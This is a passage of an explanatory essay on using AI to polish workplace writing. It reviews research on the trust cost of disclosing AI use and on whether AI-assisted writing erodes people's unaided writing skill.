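Researchers don't yet know what makes people in ordinary life wonder whether AI wrote something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews, where readers become suspicious of particular books without being prompted by a label. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers are wary to the point of paranoia, and that he is now testing whether high stakes or a bad experience makes people this wary. At work, the trigger might be a terse colleague who suddenly writes in flowing paragraphs, or ten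 emails in one morning with the same opening line.

Suspicion also falls on people who haven't used AI. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), readers who try to spot AI often rely on misleading signs such as wordiness and grammatical errors. A colleague who has always written long, formal emails may therefore face the same penalty without having used an LLM. Similarly, people's guesses about who was using suggested replies had little to do with who actually was.

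### The sender's dilemma

If readers don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, a sender who admits to using it loses the advantage of their not knowing. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments with supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and others, and found that people who disclosed their AI use consistently earned less trust than people who said nothing. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Readers who liked technology and thought AI accurate also trusted people less for disclosing, though the effect was smaller.

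In three of the cases, disclosing AI use lowered trust by 16% for a professor, 18% for a company's advertising and 20% for a graphic designer, according to AZ Big Media. None of these cases involved a polished email, but the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust also fell after milder disclosures, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the result.

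That conflicts with the finding by Sahebi and colleagues that readers did not clearly trust a work email less when AI had only refined it. Other evidence on partial help is also mixed. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which trust in emails fell as the stated share of AI rose from none to some to all. The results may differ depending on who mentions the AI. In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, the researchers described the help, whereas a sender who volunteers that AI checked the commas may make readers wonder why they mentioned it.

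Staying silent about AI use is also risky, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed it than when the user admitted it. Senders therefore keep the most trust if nobody finds out, less if they admit it, and the least if somebody else reveals it.

Suppose, for illustration, that admitting to AI use would lower Sam's trust in the lead by 10 points and being found out would lower it by 20. For a single email, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest it is usually far lower. But the lead writes to Sam all year. If each email carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance of getting through 200 emails undetected is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The lead then has about an 87% chance of being found out at some point, which may make Sam doubt the other 199 emails as well.

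Hiding AI use is therefore more likely to work for a job applicant who writes once to a stranger than for a colleague. It may also be getting riskier. European Union rules on the transparency of AI-generated content have applied since August 2026, and Anthropic has announced a watermark for text, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026). A text watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. It might show that a model produced the wording, but not whether the sender had first written a careful draft.

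In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann point out that the penalty can also encourage people to hide their AI use and punish those who follow a disclosure rule. A company that required a label on every AI-assisted email would lower trust in the staff who complied and make those who ignored the rule look like better writers.

### What colleagues at one company expect

Disclosure was not the main concern when Microsoft employees wrote about co-workers using AI on work that reaches them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, by Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, reports on a survey of 1,534 employees in July and August 2026. An optional question asked them to describe good and bad practice in their own words. The researchers could classify 991 answers, many of which made more than one point.

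| Point made in the answer | Share of the 991 answers |
|---|---|
| The sender should read and check the work first | 63.6% |
| The sender should understand it and be able to answer for it | 21.8% |
| Careless use passes work on to the reader | 18.9% |
| The sender should challenge the AI's answers | 16.6% |
| The sender should say that AI helped, and how much | 11.9% |
| The work should still sound like the sender | 6.0% |
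| Personal communication and judgements of colleagues shouldn't go to AI | 5.9% |
| Special disclosure is unnecessary, or not using AI is the real lapse | 5.0% |

In the Microsoft answers, checking came to mind far more often than labelling. Only 11.9% mentioned disclosure, but the others didn't necessarily oppose it. People who have to choose may answer differently. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, for example, about two-thirds preferred a detailed account of how AI had contributed.

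Some expectations conflict. A few of the people who wanted work to sound like its sender thought that good AI use should leave no trace, which is hard to reconcile with announcing it. Some of those who rejected special disclosure thought AI was too ordinary to mention. One respondent admired the idea of giving credit but said that everyone, including the respondent, put their work through AI because management told them to.

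About 15% of the answers described readers looking for signs that someone had checked the work, which the paper calls "the forensics of care". Half of these answers were complaints about output that nobody seemed to have reviewed, and half were about stock phrases and formatting. Long dashes made one respondent distrust the information itself.

It is understandable that a dash can make readers doubt a document's figures, even though it isn't evidence of whether they are right. Readers can't see whether the sender checked the document, so when they find a phrase that most people would have changed on a second reading, they conclude that there was no second reading. If the sender didn't fix the obvious things, readers have little reason to assume that the difficult ones were checked.

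The conclusion is often wrong. The lead may have checked every date and left a bland opening alone because it did no harm, and some people use long dashes without AI. Removing the signs doesn't solve the reader's problem either. One respondent complained about a confident, polished draft that hid the fact that nobody had verified it. These respondents could also report only the AI use they had noticed. People detect it poorly in experiments, so the respondents had probably accepted many AI-polished messages without complaint.

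Some senders try to deal with this by adding a note such as "AI-generated, please verify". Only 14 people mentioned these notes, but they found them infuriating. One described the practice as "subcontracting the work to ME". By adding the note, senders admit they haven't done the checking most respondents expected of them, and they ask the reader to do it instead. The note doesn't help the reader check, because it doesn't indicate which parts might be wrong.

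A useful note would specify what remains to be done. The lead could write, "I've checked the dates against the Acme contract, but the cost in the last paragraph is AI's estimate. Can you confirm it?" Sam would also have to verify something in this case, but the task is small and specific, and Sam may be better placed to do it. Forty-eight respondents wanted senders to explain in this way what they had checked. Others were happy to receive rough work if the sender said it was rough.

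All the respondents work for one technology company, which sells AI tools, and about 70% of them used AI several times a day. They may be more relaxed about AI than staff at a law firm or a hospital, and also more tired of its careless use. Only 10.7% of invited employees responded, perhaps those with the strongest views. The question covered code, designs and long documents as well as messages, so they may expect less checking of a two-line email.

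### Whether senders should disclose polishing

The best reason to disclose AI use is that the reader would act differently if they knew. A reader who knows that an LLM generated a market summary can check its figures. But if an LLM reworded the lead's complaint and the lead has read the result, knowing this gives Sam nothing extra to check.

Readers can't tell whether a tool has only polished a message or also added to it. In the LinkedIn experiment, posts in which the model had added an idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts it had only refined, even though the original writer had neither supplied nor checked that idea. The case for disclosure is therefore much stronger when a polishing tool adds a claim, a reason or a promise, but deleting or checking the addition is usually better.

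Fairness is another argument for disclosure. Molnar told Dolan that people who secretly use AI can seem more articulate than those who can't or won't use it, at almost no risk to themselves. This matters little in a note about a meeting room, but it does matter when someone is assessing the writing, as in a test for a copywriter's job. In that case, the sender should disclose even light polishing.

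A general duty to disclose AI polishing would burden some employees more than others. Someone who is dyslexic or writes in a second language may polish every message, and would have to attach a label to each one that lowers readers' trust and hints at a difficulty they would rather keep private. Nobody expects them to disclose that they used a spellchecker or had a colleague look over the draft. And if nearly everyone polishes, nearly every email will carry a label, and readers will soon learn nothing from it.

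A strict disclosure rule would also be hard for honest employees to follow. *The AI Memory Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 184 people worked on ideas with and without a chatbot, then tried a week later to remember which ideas they had used it for. Using AI made their recall less accurate. An employee who has to declare at the end of the month which reports AI helped with may give a false answer in good faith.

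The distinction between polishing and generating is therefore a reasonable starting point for a rule, but it fails for messages whose value depends on who wrote them. The lead might draft a sincere apology in two clumsy sentences and have an LLM turn it into two graceful paragraphs. That is polishing, yet Sam may take the graceful writing as a sign that the lead spent a long time on it. The lead would do better to send the clumsy version, because labeling the polished one as AI-assisted would spoil the apology and leaving it unlabeled would let Sam believe something false.

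For routine messages, a team could agree on rules once instead of labelling each email. Anyone could use AI for wording, the sender would answer for every statement, and people would disclose AI use when it supplied the content or when a colleague asked. Schilke and Reimann suggest in an article for the University of Arizona that the penalty might be smaller in a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted. They haven't tested this, but it fits the finding that hosts lost no trust when everyone on the site used the same tool. An agreement would also make exposure less damaging, because Sam could hardly feel deceived if the lead had used AI in a way the whole team allowed.

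## Whether people who write with AI lose the ability to write

A team can agree that everyone may polish their emails, but that doesn't tell the project lead what a year of polishing will do to their own writing. Many studies that seem to answer this question measure something else. Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | How to measure it in the lead |
|---|---|
| Quality of text written with AI | Judge the polished email to Sam |
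| Quality of later unaided writing | Take the tool away and judge the next email |
| Willingness to write unaided | Offer the tool and see how often the lead writes without it |
| Confidence and sense of authorship | Ask whether the lead feels able to write well, and whether the polished email feels like their own |

Only the quality of later unaided writing measures skill, because other outcomes can change while skill stays the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. Similarly, a lead who always presses Polish may be able to write a good email alone but prefer to save time.

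### The argument from lost practice

The worry about skill rests on four premises:

1. Writing is practice, so people get better at it, or stay good at it, by doing it.
2. Having an LLM do some of the writing removes some of the practice.
3. People who practise less end up less skilled.
4. The skill still matters when AI is available.
5. So people who write with AI lose something that matters.

Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, applies the argument to junior lawyers. They learn by drafting a memo, getting a senior lawyer's corrections, and revising it. If AI writes the draft, they miss the part that teaches them most. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) hypothesizes that students who delegate to AI become less able to work alone, and so delegate more.

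The main counterargument is that people can learn from a good rewrite. A lead who compares the blunt draft written for Sam with the complete version can see how to turn a demand into a request while keeping the deadline. People have always learned to write partly by reading, and an LLM can show them a better version of their own email within seconds.

### Practising cover letters with AI

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested the argument against this reply in *Coach not crutch* (first titled *Learning not cheating*). In their first experiment, 2,238 adults tried to improve a badly written cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on another bad letter with an AI tool, practise on it without AI, or not practise. The tool rewrote the letter according to the five principles,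 and participants could edit the result. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting blocked.

People who practised with AI spent slightly less time practising than those who practised alone (3.73 minutes against 4.17) and pressed about a quarter as many keys, but they wrote better letters in the unaided test. Nearly two-thirds of surveyed forecasters had predicted that practising alone would teach people more.

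Two further experiments compared AI practice with other kinds of help. In one, some participants got comments and a rewritten letter from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, while others searched Google for tips and examples. In the other, some participants just looked at a letter the AI tool had rewritten and couldn't edit it. The table shows the advantage in later unaided writing, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows how often separate raters, comparing pairs of letters from different groups, preferred to interview each group's applicants.

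| Comparison | Same-day test | Next-day test | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI practice or practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 | 54% or 50% |
| AI practice or an editor's feedback | 0.20 | none | 51% or 51% |
| AI practice or a Google search | 0.46 | none | 51% or 47% |
| Seeing an AI example or practising alone | 0.37 | 0.32 | 52% or 47% |

People who only looked at the example did as well as those who practised with the tool, although they spent over two minutes less. They had typed nothing, so they could only have learned by reading, which supports the reply to the argument.

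The results also cast some doubt on the first premise. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all, even though they had received one suggestion for improvement. Four minutes is very little practice. But Cline, drawing on psychological research, says the practice that builds expertise involves work slightly beyond a person's present ability, with immediate feedback and a chance to correct mistakes. Few office emails are like that, and people probably stop learning from routine ones they have been writing for years.

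The gains may be smaller than they appear. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so participants may partly have learned to write for the test. Human raters saw smaller differences, and had no preference between letters from people who had worked with AI and letters from people who had worked with an editor. Participants had also just taken a lesson on what to notice in a rewrite. Someone who is tired and presses Polish at work gets no such lesson and may not read the result closely.

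Participants in the test had to repair someone else's letter, which is close to the skill that AI polishing replaces, but they didn't have to decide what to tell a colleague whose work was late. Because they used the tool only once, the experiments can't show what happens to someone who uses it every day.

### Essays written a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, waited longer before testing people without AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. About a week later, all the students had 20 minutes to write another essay on the same topic, with no AI, notes or internet.

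Essays by students with AI access were 0.34 standard deviations better in the first session and 0.24 better a week later, though the later difference could be chance. Graders also marked these students' later essays 0.27 standard deviations higher for style and clarity, a statistically significant difference. Better knowledge of the topic may explain some of this, because people write more clearly about things they understand, and these students had also scored higher on a test of the topic.

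Students with access to AI lost little writing practice. Writing activities took up about 48% of their study time, compared with 53% for the others, a difference of less than two minutes. They spent more of their time reading and searching instead. Most who used AI asked it to explain things. Lost practice could be a much bigger problem for someone who has AI write everything, and on Freelancer.com workers sent most of the AI tool's drafts within a minute.

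A few students, 9% of those who used AI (probably six or seven people), did have it do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.14 standard deviations worse. This result is only suggestive, because the group was small and its members chose to work this way. It does show that the quality of AI-assisted text can be a very misleading measure of skill.

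### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) did more than any other study to spread the worry. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with an LLM, one with a search engine and one with no tools, and each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. The researchers measured brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through sensors on the scalp.

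The LLM group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of their brains was least coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that those who had used the LLM wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used the LLM. The former LLM users had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were under-engaged. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that over four months LLM users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

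None of this shows that anyone became worse at writing. People who let a tool do some of a task will probably think less about it. They are also likely to have trouble quoting an essay if they didn't compose all its sentences. Lira and colleagues point out that the study didn't test unaided writing skill.

The fourth session came closest to one, but it had no comparison group that wrote all four essays unaided. So it is impossible to tell whether the former LLM users' brain activity differed because of their earlier LLM use or because of something else about the fourth session. In a published comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also note that participants were writing on topics they had already seen, and that familiarity alone could change both their brain activity and their essays.

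Stanković and colleagues' main objection is to the small sample. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. A simpler calculation shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold for significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

With 18 people per group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.93 standard deviations or larger, which is more than twice the 0.38 effect of AI practice on cover letters. Detecting an effect of 0.38 takes about 109 people per group. Small studies can also overestimate the effects they detect, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance.

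The comment also lists inconsistencies in the paper. The paper says in one place that the former LLM users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than the other group did, and says the opposite in another. In one frequency band, the LLM group had more significant connections than the group without tools, contrary to the general conclusion. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into the experiment. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that people feel less ownership of essays written with an LLM, but very weak evidence about skill.

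### Feeling like the author

Limits on AI use may protect the sense of authorship. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 students to write a short essay with no, limited or unlimited access to an LLM. Students with limited access could send three prompts and got short answers with general guidance. Graders gave all three groups almost the same scores, 88 to 89%.

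Five of the eight students limited to three prompts would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six in the unlimited group were unsure. Students with three prompts asked the chatbot more often for major revisions, while those with no limit asked more often for small changes of wording. The unlimited group also took longer on average (30.4 minutes) than the students without AI (22.5 minutes).

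With eight people per group, the pilot would probably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, so the similar grades are weak evidence of no difference. The limited chatbot both rationed prompts and refused to write at length, and either could explain the students' stronger sense of ownership. The students never wrote a later essay without AI, so the pilot measured the quality of assisted text and the sense of authorship, but not skill.

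Heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but a person can feel that way about one essay and still be sure they could write a good one. A pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), suggests that AI may weaken the usual link between feeling like the author of a text and feeling confident as a writer, though some of its groups had only two people.

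Confidence is a poor guide to what someone has learned, so workers' own beliefs about whether they have lost the ability to write are not good evidence. Participants who practised cover letters with AI improved more than those who practised alone, but thought they had learned about the same amount. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. The actual effect was 3.9 points.

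### What happens to other skills

The third premise, that less practice lowers skill, has more support outside writing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another experiment. On a surprise test 45 days later, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

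Using AI can also make people less willing to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who never had it. The harm was greatest among people who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints. Giving up can lower a score without any loss of ability, but people who kept giving up over months would also practice less.

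*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. People who had asked for AI help also did worse than their results with AI would have predicted, so a manager who judges a trainee only by AI-assisted work may overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

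To explain why AI would harm people's mathematics but help their cover letters, Lira and colleagues suggest that the answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how to reach it, whereas a well-written letter shows the principles of good writing. A reader can see that the paragraphs are short and the request comes first. This explanation is plausible for wording but less so for judgement, because the complete version of the lead's email shows that the word "again" stayed in but not why. And if the tool keeps producing versions like the vague one, the lead may learn to leave out deadlines.

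These experiments tested people who were still learning. The best-known evidence on whether people lose a skill they already have comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of cases before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Spotting a growth in moving images is also very unlike writing an email, and doctors may learn less from an AI tool that marks the growth than writers learn from a rewrite.

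### Whether the skill still matters

Losing the ability to write may be worse than forgetting how to do long division, because AI isn't always available and the sender has to judge its work. The lead also has to explain the missed deadline in a meeting, where nobody can polish a sentence before saying it. And the lead has to notice when a rewrite changes the meaning, as when Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason while correcting the grammar.

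Someone might lose the ability to write a text but still be able to judge one, just as many people can recognise a good speech but couldn't write one. It is unknown how much these two abilities depend on each other in office writing. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), which is about expertise in general, argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI existed. It predicts that these gains may fade when those experts retire.

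Some evidence suggests that differences in ability still show in AI-assisted work. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports that computing students who did well on one essay tended to do well on the next, and that using AI for the second essay had no detectable effect on its quality. But in one year of the study, AI users averaged 14.83 out of 16 and the others 14.50, which left little room for improvement. The Freelancer.com studies suggest the opposite, since the proposal tool helped the weakest writers most. Writing skill probably matters less than it used to for producing presentable text, but still matters for judging whether the text is right.

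### Words that spread into speech

Habits from AI text seem to reach people's unaided language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) studied words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became more common in podcasts, including in spontaneous speech. It also became more common in a set of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, as did "comprehend", "boast" and "swift". For "delve", the researchers compared actual use with a synthetic control, an estimate of how common the word would have been without ChatGPT, based on words that had followed a similar trend.

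The podcasts are better evidence because some of the academic speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had polished. But even the podcast data only show a trend across all speakers. People who never use an LLM can pick up "delve" from colleagues who do, so the figures don't show how much any one user's speech has changed.

People can change their vocabulary without losing skill. Someone who has started to write "swift" instead of "quick" can still write "quick", and the reader will understand the email just as well. People have long borrowed words from newspapers, bosses and television. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to find that people's unaided messages had become less clear, less accurate or less suited to the reader, or that people could no longer write in another style when asked.

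A new habit can still do harm if it makes people sound alike or leads readers to suspect AI. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, however, students didn't keep the style of AI text when they later wrote without it. Access to AI for the first essay raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written by 22.2 percentage points. In the unaided essay a week later, the difference was a negligible 0.7 points. The later essays were also no more alike than those of students who had never had access. But one session may be too little to change how someone writes, since the podcast trends built up over many months.

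### The missing workplace study

No published study appears to have followed employees' unaided writing through months of polishing with AI. The closest research is a trial with patent lawyers, registered as Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, of a tool that helps draft and critique patent claims, the part of a patent that defines what the invention covers. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better when they later worked without it, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why a suggested change is an improvement, while junior lawyers just accept it. The juniors didn't get worse, but the result fits Cline's concern that they learn less from reading a draft than from writing one.

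In an experiment described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, law students who used AI to summarise unfamiliar legal sources later wrote a better analysis without it. Their better summaries may have given them more to work with, in which case they were better prepared rather than better at writing. Midwest Frontier AI also notes that the comparison group used AI, but only to edit at the end.

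Polishing could help second-language writers more than most, by showing them a natural way to say what they meant, but it could also let them stop searching for the words themselves. The evidence on these writers is just as thin. In *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025), school pupils learning English used an AI writing tool in class, then wrote an unaided essay two to three weeks later. They wrote on the same topic both times, so a good essay could reflect remembered content as well as better English. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) followed 283 Estonian students for a semester. They asked how helpful the students found AI's feedback but didn't test how well they wrote without it.

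A study could settle the matter at a company that hasn't yet given its staff an AI writing tool. A random half of the staff would get the tool now and the rest a year later. Before the start and after three, six and twelve months, everyone would spend half an hour under supervision writing two or three messages from a sheet of facts, such as a complaint to a colleague, a refusal to a customer and a warning about a machine. Colleagues who didn't know who had the tool would judge whether each message was clear, complete and suitable in tone.

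Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 393 people in each half to finish the study. The researchers would also need to record who used AI to polish their own drafts and who used it to generate whole messages, and to report results separately for new employees and second-language writers. They could measure willingness by letting people pay a little of their fee to use AI in one of the tests, and confidence by asking them to predict their scores.

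The hardest part would be the comparison group, since its members could use ChatGPT on their phones. The company might pay them to write unaided, or the researchers might instead compare people who use AI to rewrite their drafts with people who use it only for comments. After the last test, some of the people with the tool could stop using it for a month and then retake the test. If their writing recovered quickly, they had only been out of practice, which is much less serious than having lost the skill.
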